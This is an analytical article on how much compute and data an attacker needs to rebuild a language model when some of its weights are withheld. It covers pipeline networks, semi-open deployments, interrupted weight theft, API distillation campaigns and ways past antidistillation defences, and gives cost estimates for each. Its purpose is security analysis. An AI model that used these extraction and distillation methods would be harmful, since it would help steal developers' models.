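# The compute and data needed to rebuild a language model when part of its weights is missing

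## What is withheld, and what counts as recovering the model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Its behavior depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step until the predictions are good. A small model has about a billion weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. Even with the code, the design and the training text, an outsider would still have to pay for a training run to get a working model. Copying finished weights costs almost nothing, so developers who sell access to a model guard them.

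An outsider who has only some of a model's weights can replace the missing ones with random numbers and train the model until it works again. Whether hiding part of a model protects all of it depends on how much compute and data this takes compared with training from scratch.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) in a table called the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 16 in Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B and 80 in the larger Llama 2 70B. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block mixes information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) processes each vector separately. Each block adds its result to its input vector through a skip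 connection. After the last layer, an output projection turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A transformer is a chain of functions, $F = f_S \circ \dots \circ f_1$, in which each layer receives vectors computed by the layers below it. Nothing outside the model fixes what the numbers in those vectors mean. Training settles that for all the layers together, so a layer is of little use outside its stack. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They pick a boundary between two layers, multiply the weights just below it by a random invertible matrix $T$, and multiply the weights just above it by $T^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the model computes exactly what it did before, but a lower half from before the change no longer fits an upper half from after it. When they stitched Llama 3.2 1B together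 from layers mismatched in this way, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty; lower is better) started above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights.

The same trick shows that an attacker doesn't need the original weights, because infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function and any of them will do. Some gaps also do less damage than this. When a layer is missing, the skip connections carry vectors past it, so the next layer receives a slightly out-of-date vector, which is much less harmful than one in the wrong coordinates.

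### Three ways to end up with part of a model

Some projects train or run a model on machines that belong to strangers. In data-parallel training, as *SENTINEL* (2026) explains, every worker keeps a full copy, so nothing is withheld. In pipeline-parallel training, each worker keeps only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Networks that run finished models divide them in a similar way. In *VeriLLM* (2025), each group of machines hosts one block of layers and sends its output vectors to the next group. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) relies on gaming graphics cards to run slices of a model over the public internet.

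Such networks have a commercial reason to keep any one participant from getting the whole model. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes paying participants with a share in the model they train. Anyone who extracted the whole model could serve it from a data center at lower cost, which would make the shares worthless.

In such a network, an attacker normally holds only part of the model. Participants can leave and rejoin under new names, and each time they may land on a different stage. For an attacker with a share $p$ of the machines, in a network with $R$ copies of each of $S$ stages, Long and colleagues put the chance of having seen every stage after $T$ reassignments at $[1-(1-p)^{RT}]^S$. With 1% of the machines, ten copies of each of 20 stages, and ten reassignments, the attacker has seen about 13 stages on average, but has only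 about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having seen all 20. How much those 13 stages help in rebuilding the model is therefore a practical question. Long and colleagues consider an attacker who keeps the collected weights fixed and trains the missing ones. They express the compute this takes as a fraction $\alpha$ of the original training compute, but give no value for $\alpha$.

A second setting is a model that runs on the customer's own computers. Hospitals, for example, may be unable to send patient data to an outside service, and the vendor may be unwilling to hand over the weights. The vendor can hide weights in a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, which is a walled-off part of a processor whose contents stay hidden even from the operating system. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) explains that these environments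 have too little memory and are far too slow to run a whole language model. Most of the computation therefore has to happen outside them, where whoever controls the machine can read parameters, memory and intermediate vectors. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "semi-open" model, in which the vendor keeps a few layers in secure hardware and leaves the others in the open, where the customer can also fine-tune them.

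The remaining case is a theft interrupted partway, which is possible because weights are large files that take time to copy. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that its security staff could notice and block a copy in progress. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model such a theft with a fixed daily chance of detection. They count it as failed if the defender detects it before the copy is complete, and they assume that part of a model is "far less valuable" than all of it. That simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but it assumes an answer to the question examined here. If a thief who got 90% of the weights could restore the rest for 1% of the training cost, interrupting the copy would have achieved little.

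### Ten percent of what

The withheld fraction, written $f$, is the share of a model's parameters that the attacker does not have. Papers and security staff also use the share of layers or the share of bytes, and the three can differ greatly. The table gives all three for Llama 3.2 1B, calculated from the dimensions Meta publishes. The model has 1.24 billion parameters, assumed to be stored at 16 bits each, and uses the same matrix for its embedding and its output projection.

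| What is missing | Share of layers | Share of parameters ($f$) | Share of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two whole layers | 12.5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| The embedding matrix | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| The MLP block of every layer | no layer whole | 65% | 65% |
| 15 of the 16 bits of every number | 0% | 0% | 94% |

In large models, the share of layers withheld nearly equals the share of parameters withheld, because the embedding is a tiny part of the total. For example, eight of the 80 layers of Llama 2 70B are 10% of its layers and 9.9% of its parameters. Huang and colleagues describe their "secured ratio" as a share of parameters, but it is a share of layers. For Llama 2 70B, their results table gives it as 2.50%, which is two layers of 80, while their text gives 1.25% for the same deployment.

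Bytes are a misleading measure of how much of a model is missing. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model to about a sixteenth of its size by storing every parameter in a very coarse form, then restored most of its performance with about 0.01% as many tokens as its developer used to pretrain it. More than nine tenths of the bytes were gone, yet $f$ as defined above was 0. So a defender who interrupts copying after a tenth of the bytes have left cannot conclude that 90% of the model is safe.

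Scrambled weights are an awkward case because the model can fail even when no parameter is missing. In the main attack that Long and colleagues test, the attacker has collected every layer, but at different times, so no two adjacent layers fit together. The attacker lacks the matrices that would align the layers, and recovering them may not take the same compute and data as rebuilding a missing layer.

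### What else the attacker has

Two attackers with the same $f$ can face very different bills, depending on what they have besides the weights.

The weakest attacker has only public text to train on. They fill the missing weights with random numbers and train the model on ordinary next-token prediction. Nearly every analysis also assumes the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the missing layers. Huang and colleagues assume this because earlier work found that the attack is considerably more effective when the replacement has the same architecture.

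An attacker with query access can use the complete model as a teacher, a model whose outputs serve as training targets. The attacker sends it prompts, through a paid interface or on the machine that runs the protected version, and trains the incomplete copy to give the same answers. This is distillation, and it doesn't require any of the original model's weights. If the attacker does have some, what matters is how much those weights help beyond distillation alone.

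Boundary activations are the vectors that pass between the held layers and the missing ones. A participant in a pipeline network sees them because it relays them. In the semi-open setting of Huang and colleagues, the attacker sees the secure hardware's output vectors. An attacker who also holds everything below the missing block can compute its inputs, and so has both its inputs and its outputs. They can then train a replacement for that block alone. For Llama 3.2 1B, the training target is 2,048 numbers per token, whereas ordinary training supplies only the identity of the next token. In some arrangements, the activations are useful for more than training. Long and colleagues show that if the same input passes through the network at two different times, an attacker can solve for the matrix that lines up two mismatched layers, and recovery then takes almost no compute.

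The attacker may also have some of the original training data. Long and colleagues treat code and data as completely open, since their scheme protects only the weights. *MirageNet* (2026), a scheme for models on customers' devices, assumes a more typical commercial case, in which the data is secret but an attacker may obtain part of it, for instance by testing whether the model was trained on particular texts.

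### Relative recovery cost

Long and colleagues supply the measure that makes these cases comparable. Let $\hat{M}$ be the original model and $M'$ the attacker's rebuilt one, and let $C$ be the compute it takes to obtain each, counted in arithmetic operations, hours of processor time or money. The relative recovery cost is

$$\frac{C(M')}{C(\hat{M})}$$

and it is valid only if the two models perform equally well to within a stated tolerance, such as half a point of perplexity. Long and colleagues call it the excludability ratio, after the economists' term for a seller's ability to keep out people who have not paid. $C(M')$ includes whatever the attacker spent on getting the held weights in the first place.

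The definition assumes the best possible attack, which no experiment can guarantee. A measured ratio of 0.6 means that one particular attack needed 60% of the resources of a fresh training run. A better attack could only lower that figure, so the measurement gives an upper bound, whereas a protection scheme needs a lower bound.

The ratio is 0 when nothing is missing, apart from the cost of getting the weights. It is 1 when everything is missing and the attacker has the recipe and the data but no teacher, because they have to repeat the training run. (A teacher can lower that endpoint, at some loss of quality.) The argument is about the values in between. Suppose a model cost \$100 million to train, and its owner hides 2.5% of it. If cost rises in a straight line with $f$, an attacker can restore the model for \$2.5 million, and the owner has gained little protection. If the curve rises almost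 to 1 at the start, restoring the same 2.5% costs nearly \$100 million. If it stays flat until most of the model is missing, hiding a few layers is close to useless. Semi-open deployment makes sense only if the curve rises steeply at the start. There is also no reason to expect a single curve, since ten missing layers at the bottom may cost more or less to replace than ten at the top.

How high the ratio has to be is a matter of judgment, and the proposed threshold has fallen. Long's 2024 paper set a very strict one, under which no actor or group of actors can ever extract a usable version of the model without spending more compute than training it from scratch would take. This means that the weights an attacker already has must be worthless as a head start. The 2026 paper, on which Long is the first author, sets a lower threshold. It suggests that a ratio above 0.1 very likely puts recovery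 out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions. That depends on who is attacking. A tenth of a training bill of several hundred million dollars is tens of millions, which would stop a hobbyist but not a government or a large competitor.

### Recovered to what level

All these ratios also depend on the level of performance at which the experimenter considers the model recovered. Full recovery means matching the original model's performance. Experimenters mostly use a lower threshold, because full recovery could take as much compute and data as the attack they are trying to measure.

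Long and colleagues use a perplexity of 20 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as their reference point for Llama 3.2 1B. That is a modest level. In the same paper GPT-2 XL, an older design of similar size, gets to a perplexity of about 24 on the same collection after training from scratch on only 1.9 billion tokens. (The two models cut text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.)

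A low target can bias the ratio in either direction. Suppose the weights the attacker holds save one billion tokens of training, whatever the target. The ratio is then 0.5 for a target that takes two billion tokens to reach from scratch and 0.9 for one that takes ten billion, so the low target makes the protection look weaker than it is. Suppose instead that those weights contain most of what a very long training run produced, and that refitting the missing part takes only a billion tokens. As the target rises, the attacker still needs about a billion tokens while training from scratch needs more and more, so the ratio falls toward zero and the low target makes the protection look stronger than it is. Which case is closer to the truth is probably the biggest uncertainty in interpreting the experiments.

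Huang and colleagues measure recovery with benchmark scores. They divide the rebuilt model's score on each of sixteen tests by the original's and call the mean of these results the average distillation ratio. The ratio shows how far an attacker got with a given set of training examples, but it doesn't account for compute or show how much further a larger budget would have gone. Its scale also doesn't start at zero, because several of the tests are multiple choice. On two-choice questions, random guessing scores 50%, which is 62.5% of the score of a model that gets 80% right. With all of Llama 2 70B hidden, the average distillation ratio was still 22.8%.

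## What training from scratch and distilling through an API cost

An attacker who holds part of a model's weights can train a new model from scratch, train one on the complete model's answers, or download one that another developer has published, instead of rebuilding the missing part. The partial weights are worth having only if rebuilding the rest costs less than all three alternatives, so the comparison requires a cost estimate for each.

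### Training from scratch

A training run takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. Developers usually report total compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. The table covers the models in the recovery experiments and DeepSeek-V3, a large model whose developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published an unusually full account of its costs in December 2024. The token counts and GPU-hours come from the developers' papers and model cards. The last column gives the cost at \$2 per GPU-hour, the rental price in DeepSeek's estimate.

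| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Published GPU-hours | Cost at \$2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 184,320 (A100) | \$0.4 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 1,720,320 (A100) | \$3.4 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | up to 9 trillion | 370,000 (H100) | \$0.7 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | up to 36 trillion | none | about \$0.2 million (estimate) |
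| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,788,000 (H800) | \$5.6 million |

The A100 is an older chip that rents for less than \$2 an hour, so the Llama 2 cost estimates are probably too high. Alibaba gives no GPU-hours for its Qwen3-0.6B model, so the estimate assumes that the model trained on all 36 trillion tokens and that the hardware ran at 40% of its peak speed, which is about what Meta's Llama 2 figures imply.

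Long and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, which is a poor example of training from scratch because Meta pruned it from an 8-billion-parameter model and then trained it with that model and a 70-billion-parameter one as teachers. The 370,000 hours probably include running those teachers. Training a model of the same size from a random start, without teachers, on 9 trillion tokens would take about 47,000 H100 hours at 40% of peak speed, or a little under \$100,000. That model might be worse than Llama 3.2 1B, because it would lack whatever Llama inherited from the larger models. Nobody has published the cost of matching Llama 3.2 1B from a random start.

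The cost also falls steeply with a less demanding target. Training a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B to the modest perplexity that GPT-2 XL reached after 1.9 billion tokens would take about ten GPU-hours, or \$20. When an experiment measures recovery to a similar level, both costs being compared are small.

DeepSeek's \$5.6 million covers only the final training run and, as DeepSeek notes, leaves out earlier research and test runs. An attacker who copies a published recipe also skips most of that research, so the cost of the final run is roughly the right comparison for that attacker's costs. An attacker without the recipe would pay more, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

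Much less information is public for closed frontier models, because their developers generally don't publish parameter counts, token counts or GPU-hours. Most of the public cost figures come from executives' remarks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than \$100 million, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Neither said what his figure included.

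Newer models also go through much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most compute-intensive part of training after pretraining. DeepSeek put its cost at about \$294,000 for R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, which is much less than V3's pretraining cost. For closed models, the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning is mostly unknown.

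### Matching the teacher's full output distribution

Distillation can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary (128,256 numbers for Llama 3.2) instead of on the next token alone. After "The capital of Australia is", a web page supplies only "Canberra", while the teacher's distribution also shows that "Sydney" is a much more likely mistake than "purple". Each token carries more information, so the student may need fewer tokens.

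Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how far this goes. Their starting point is the usual formula for the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters after ordinary training on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. Adding parameters or tokens reduces the loss by less and less.

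To find the equivalent for distillation, they trained six teachers with between 198 million and 7.75 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained students of several sizes on each teacher's output distribution alone. In other runs, they held the student fixed and varied the teacher's size and training data. Across the study, models ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a student's result can be predicted from its size, its token count and the teacher's loss.

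Distillation was more efficient than ordinary pretraining under two conditions. First, a teacher must already exist or have other uses that justify training it. An attacker meets this condition because the victim has already trained the teacher. Second, the student's training compute must stay below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary pretraining does at least as well, and with enough data, distillation can't reach a lower loss. This is plausibly because the teacher's distribution is a cleaner signal than raw text but includes the teacher's errors, which matter more as the student improves.

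*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the claim that pretraining a model and distilling one take about the same order of compute. That is a fair rule of thumb, though the scaling law predicts a saving at moderate budgets that disappears at large ones. Running the teacher also uses up part of the saving, and Busbridge and colleagues leave that compute out of the budgets they use to compare students. A teacher the same size as the student adds two operations per parameter per token to the student's six, so distillation saves compute only if it reaches the target with less than three quarters of the tokens that pretraining needs. Busbridge and colleagues' longest runs are also far shorter than the 9 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.2 1B, so applying the law to a full-length run is an extrapolation.

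Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse, an effect called the capacity gap. They attribute it to a difference in what the two models can learn, which isn't always a difference in size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) reports that the best teacher's size grows in proportion to the student's. Most of its evidence comes from models under 3 billion parameters, though some extends to 7 billion. An attacker who rebuilds a model at its original size should mostly avoid this problem, but one who distills a frontier model into a model small enough to train cheaply will probably run into it.

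Few attackers can get full distributions from a commercial API. Providers return text, sometimes with probabilities for a handful of likely tokens. The access is much better in two of the settings that partial weights come from. In a semi-open deployment that leaves the last layers in the open, the customer's own machine computes the full distribution for any text the customer chooses. In a pipeline network, so does the machine that runs the final stage. These attackers pay for hardware time, with no charge per token and no provider watching for odd traffic. (A vendor could still limit how many queries the secure hardware answers.)

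Buying the same amount of text, 9 trillion tokens, through an API would cost \$135 million at \$15 per million output tokens, the list price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is more than a thousand times the estimated compute cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B on that many tokens of free text. API distillation is therefore practical only when it starts from a pretrained model.

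### Fine-tuning on sampled answers

The cheaper method is to collect a limited number of answers and fine-tune an existing model on them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as having a query budget and no access to the target's internals. Sampled answers give a noisier training signal than full distributions, but Javaheri and colleagues prove that the two signals are equal on average if the teacher samples its answers at its normal randomness setting. With unlimited answers, training on samples and training on full distributions would therefore converge. At realistic prices, the attacker has few answers, and they cover only the subjects the attacker thought to ask about.

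The best public record of the scale of API distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewording politically sensitive replies |
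| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, coordinating tools |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The table also includes some uses that are not strictly distillation. For example, DeepSeek's grading prompts had Claude score answers during reinforcement learning, which doesn't require copying answers written by Claude.

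Fortune (2026) reported these findings as allegations, and they remain Anthropic's account alone. Anthropic says it matched request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies, to specific laboratories, but it didn't publish the underlying records. DeepSeek faced a similar accusation about its R1 model in early 2025, but Javaheri and colleagues say that accusation was later rebutted.

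In 2026 Google also described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations that Anthropic had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news story carried by WDEZ, these included distillation by seven laboratories in China, among them Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, with the largest campaign linked to Alibaba. The same month, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. Javaheri and colleagues cite the advisory as evidence that attackers also distill the smaller and cheaper closed models.

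Anthropic's February post counts exchanges, not tokens, so the price can only be estimated. If each exchange has 2,000 tokens of prompt and 2,000 of answer, it costs 3.6 cents at Claude Sonnet 4.6's list price of \$3 per million input tokens and \$15 per million output tokens. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost about \$5,400, MiniMax's 13 million about \$470,000, and all three campaigns about \$600,000. Coding agents often send much longer prompts, and with 20,000 tokens of prompt per exchange the total would be about \$1.5 million. Resellers and fraudulent accounts may have made the real bill quite different.

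Even so, the answers would total only about 33 billion tokens, roughly 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data. For about a tenth of the cost of V3's final run, a company could buy many worked examples of a few valuable skills, but it would still need a capable model to train on them. The disclosures also don't show how much training on the answers improved the accused companies' models.

### What sampled answers recover

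Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, write that distilled models have matched and sometimes surpassed their teachers at a fraction of the cost. Results in controlled experiments have been more modest, at least for small models. Javaheri and colleagues tested several openly available models with no added math training, after training on a teacher's worked solutions, after reinforcement learning alone, and after training on the solutions followed by reinforcement learning. They scored each version by its average accuracy on three sets of math problems. For most of the models, the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

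| Starting model | Untrained | Teacher's solutions only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

Combining reinforcement learning with the teacher's solutions gave the best results for every model here. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the teacher's solutions added six or seven points for the Llama and Gemma models but about one point or less for the three Qwen models. An attacker with no access to a teacher would therefore have done nearly as well on the Qwen models.

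The smallest Qwen model can be compared directly with its teacher, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning, which is in the same table. The student scored 41.6%, about two thirds of the teacher's 64.6%. This was in a narrow subject where answers are easy to check, and a student a third the size of its teacher may never have been able to match it. The experiments don't measure how much of a teacher's general knowledge or skill in other fields would carry over.

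Providers try to limit what a student can learn by hiding the model's full reasoning and returning a summary of it. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether this helps, first with the open 14-billion-parameter teacher, whose full reasoning they could see. They trained one copy of the Llama model on full reasoning and another on material derived from summaries. Straight after distillation, the summary-based student scored 14.9%, against 19.8% for the other. After reinforcement learning, both scored about 22% on the harder two of the three problem sets, compared with 16% for reinforcement learning alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the summary-based student still trailed, with 36.7% against 48.7%, but a second round of training on harder problems closed the gap. So for this student, hiding the full reasoning meant some extra training for the attacker but gave little protection.

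Javaheri and colleagues found much the same when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Trained on those models' full reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, the Llama student reached 29.1% and 28.8%, slightly below the 30.5% it reached with the open Qwen teacher. The gap may be noise, but the free teacher did as well as the two paid ones. A student with 3 billion parameters is probably too small to learn the differences between these teachers. It is unclear whether that would hold for a student a hundred times larger, because they could not afford reinforcement learning on anything bigger than 3 billion parameters.

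The same study tested a defense called antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's answers to make them worse training material. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student, moderate alteration cut the score after distillation from 38.0% to 30.7%, but reinforcement learning then erased the difference. Javaheri and colleagues take this as a sign that the defense fails. But in that experiment unaltered answers added only 0.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, so there was almost no benefit for the defense to remove. The Llama student, which does benefit from a teacher, reached 27.9% with unaltered answers, 24.3% with no teacher, and 22.3% with lightly altered answers, so the altered answers were worse than none. The drawback for the provider is that even light alteration lowered the teacher's own accuracy by a tenth.

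Collecting such answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the roughly 8,000 training questions would cost about \$120, at 1,000 output tokens each. Most of the expense comes from the reinforcement learning and, above all, from pretraining the model that the attacker starts from.

### Starting from a published model

In the experiments of Javaheri and colleagues, the choice of starting model mattered more than the teacher. Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.5% before any further training, while Llama 3.2 3B, a model of similar size, reached only 30.5% after training on a teacher's solutions and reinforcement learning. The untrained Llama scored 2.2%, which understates its ability, since it scored 12.1% in another of their tests, probably because of a different prompt. Both scores are far below Qwen's. An attacker would have gained more by switching from Llama to Qwen, both free to download, than from everything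 else in the study.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Several companies, many of them Chinese, now release large ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate rests on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of open models if their developers train with the benchmarks in mind, and which leave out skills the benchmarks don't test. Still, an attacker can download a model some distance behind the frontier for almost nothing, then pay for answers from a closed model to narrow the gap in the skills they want.

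This changes the standard for partial weights. Let $p$ be the level of performance the attacker wants and $C$ the cost of reaching it by each route. Holding part of the model saves the attacker

$$\min\{C_{\text{scratch}}(p),\ C_{\text{distill}}(p),\ C_{\text{open}}(p)\} - C_{\text{recover}}(p)$$

and if this is negative, the held weights are useless to them. The relative recovery cost considers only training from scratch, so it can make partial weights look valuable when they aren't. Take a model that cost \$100 million to train and that an attacker could restore for \$5 million, a ratio of 0.05. By the threshold of 0.1 that Long and colleagues suggest, its protection has failed. But if an open-weight model already performs as well, the attacker has no reason to spend the \$5 million. If an open-weight model plus \$1 million of answers and further training would get there, the attacker still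 has no reason to.

Sakamoto and colleagues propose publishing a model's weights in a form that is expensive to fine-tune. They assume an attacker whose budget is far below the cost of both pretraining and distilling an equivalent model, because no defense can work against someone who could make another one. Likewise, however well a vendor hides a model's layers, replacing the model can't cost more than the cheapest substitute.

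The substitutes improve over time, so speed matters as well as cost. If open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models, a thief who needs half a year to restore a stolen fragment may finish with something no better than a free download. A fragment is worth restoring only if it comes from a model so far ahead of open ones that the alternatives fall short of $p$ at any price the attacker can pay. Outsiders also know the least about the size and training cost of these models.

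Some attackers want one particular model. A hospital's supplier may have trained its model on patient records that no public model has seen, or an attacker may want the exact weights of a deployed system to search it for weaknesses. An open-weight model doesn't help much in either case, so these attackers have to compare recovering the missing weights with distilling the model. For finding weaknesses, even a distilled copy may behave too differently to be useful. Distillation is cheapest for the customer of a semi-open model, who can query it heavily on their own premises and also holds most of the weights.

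## What scaling laws and proofs predict about the missing part

The compute needed to recover withheld weights is the compute per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Compute per token is easy to count, and when the attacker has to run the whole model, it falls much less than in proportion to the withheld fraction. Total compute can then be proportional to the withheld fraction, which is the simplest guess, only if the attacker needs very few tokens. Existing theory doesn't settle how many tokens the attacker needs.

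### Compute per token

Training on a token begins with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. A backward pass then starts from the prediction error and computes gradients layer by layer, from last to first. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if a number in the model changed slightly. Each layer needs gradients for its weights, to show how to adjust them, and for its activations (the vectors that enter it), because the previous layer uses those to compute its own gradients.

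*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts as many operations for each of the two sets of gradients as for the forward pass. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, so a full training step takes the usual six. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares that rule with a more detailed count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimate.

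The rule leaves out the multiplications attention uses to compare tokens with each other, because they involve no weights. On texts of 4,096 tokens, they add about 8% to the compute of Llama 2 70B's forward pass.

An attacker who keeps the held weights fixed and trains only the missing ones avoids part of this work. The forward pass stays the same because later layers still need the output of a layer that has stopped training, as *SmartFRZ* (2024) explains. *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing* (2022) makes the same point about running the finished model. Held layers need no gradients for their weights, but they need gradients for their activations if any missing layer lies below them, because the error signal must pass through them to reach it. The backward pass can stop after the lowest missing layer, as a corollary in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026)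 proves.

If $b$ is the share of layers that lie below the lowest missing one, a step costs this fraction of a full training step:

$$\frac{1 + (1-b) + f}{3}$$

The table applies this to a model with 80 equal layers, such as Llama 2 70B.

| Missing layers | Forward pass | Gradients for activations | Gradients for weights | Total units | Share of a full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1.05 | 35% |
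| Layers 40 and 41 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.025 | 1.54 | 51% |
| Bottom 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 2.03 | 68% |
| Top 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Bottom 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 70% |
| All 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100% |

Even when very few weights are missing, each training step takes at least a third of the compute of a step that trains the whole model if the missing weights are in the top layers, and at least two thirds if they are in the bottom layers. For Llama 2 70B, retraining two missing layers on all 2 trillion of the original training tokens would cost about \$1.2 million at the top and \$2.3 million at the bottom, compared with \$3.4 million for the original training.

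Retraining missing weights scattered through the model takes as much compute per token as retraining missing weights at the bottom, because the error signal has to reach the first layer. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) includes the full activation gradients in its compute count for training only a fraction of each layer's attention heads and MLP weights. An attacker who lacks every MLP block in Llama 3.2 1B, which together hold 65% of its parameters, therefore saves only about 12% of the compute per token compared with training the whole model.

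The position of the missing layers matters much less if the attacker has the boundary activations and trains the missing block alone, because the held layers above it don't have to run. Huang and colleagues test this as one of three attacks. Training two missing layers at the bottom this way takes 0.075 units per token, or 2.5% of a full step, which is exactly proportional to $f$. If the two missing layers are at the top, the 78 layers below still have to run to supply the block's inputs, but only once per text if the attacker stores those inputs. Another of the three attacks retrains every weight, including the held ones, and saves no compute per token.

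Without boundary activations, any larger saving must come from using fewer tokens. To recover two of 80 layers with 2.5% of the training compute, the attacker could use only about 7% of the original tokens if the missing layers are at the top, or 4% if they are at the bottom. For Llama 2 70B, that is roughly 140 billion tokens for the top layers and 74 billion for the bottom.

### How many tokens a fragment needs

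Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, for a given compute budget, training works best with about 20 tokens per parameter. If this rule applied to the missing part alone, two layers of Llama 2 70B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, would need 34 billion tokens, or 1.7% of the original 2 trillion. Because each token would also take less compute, recovery would use about 0.6% of the original training compute for the top two layers and 1.2% for the bottom two. Restoring them would cost \$20,000 to \$40,000.

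The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter is fairly solid for whole models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three ways to count the parameters of the models behind the rule. The counts differ by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stays near 20 under all three. (Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results.) The rule is about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. It doesn't mean that each parameter needs 20 tokens before it works. GPT-3 trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.2 1B trained on as many as 7,000.

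The same paper also supports a much higher estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss as a sum of separate terms for model size and data, and argue that the data term shouldn't depend on the number of parameters. Applied literally to a fragment, this means that training 1.7 billion parameters takes as many tokens as training 70 billion. The relative recovery cost of the two layers would then be the full 35% or 68% from the table. This estimate is probably too high, since it ignores what the layers the attacker holds have already learned.

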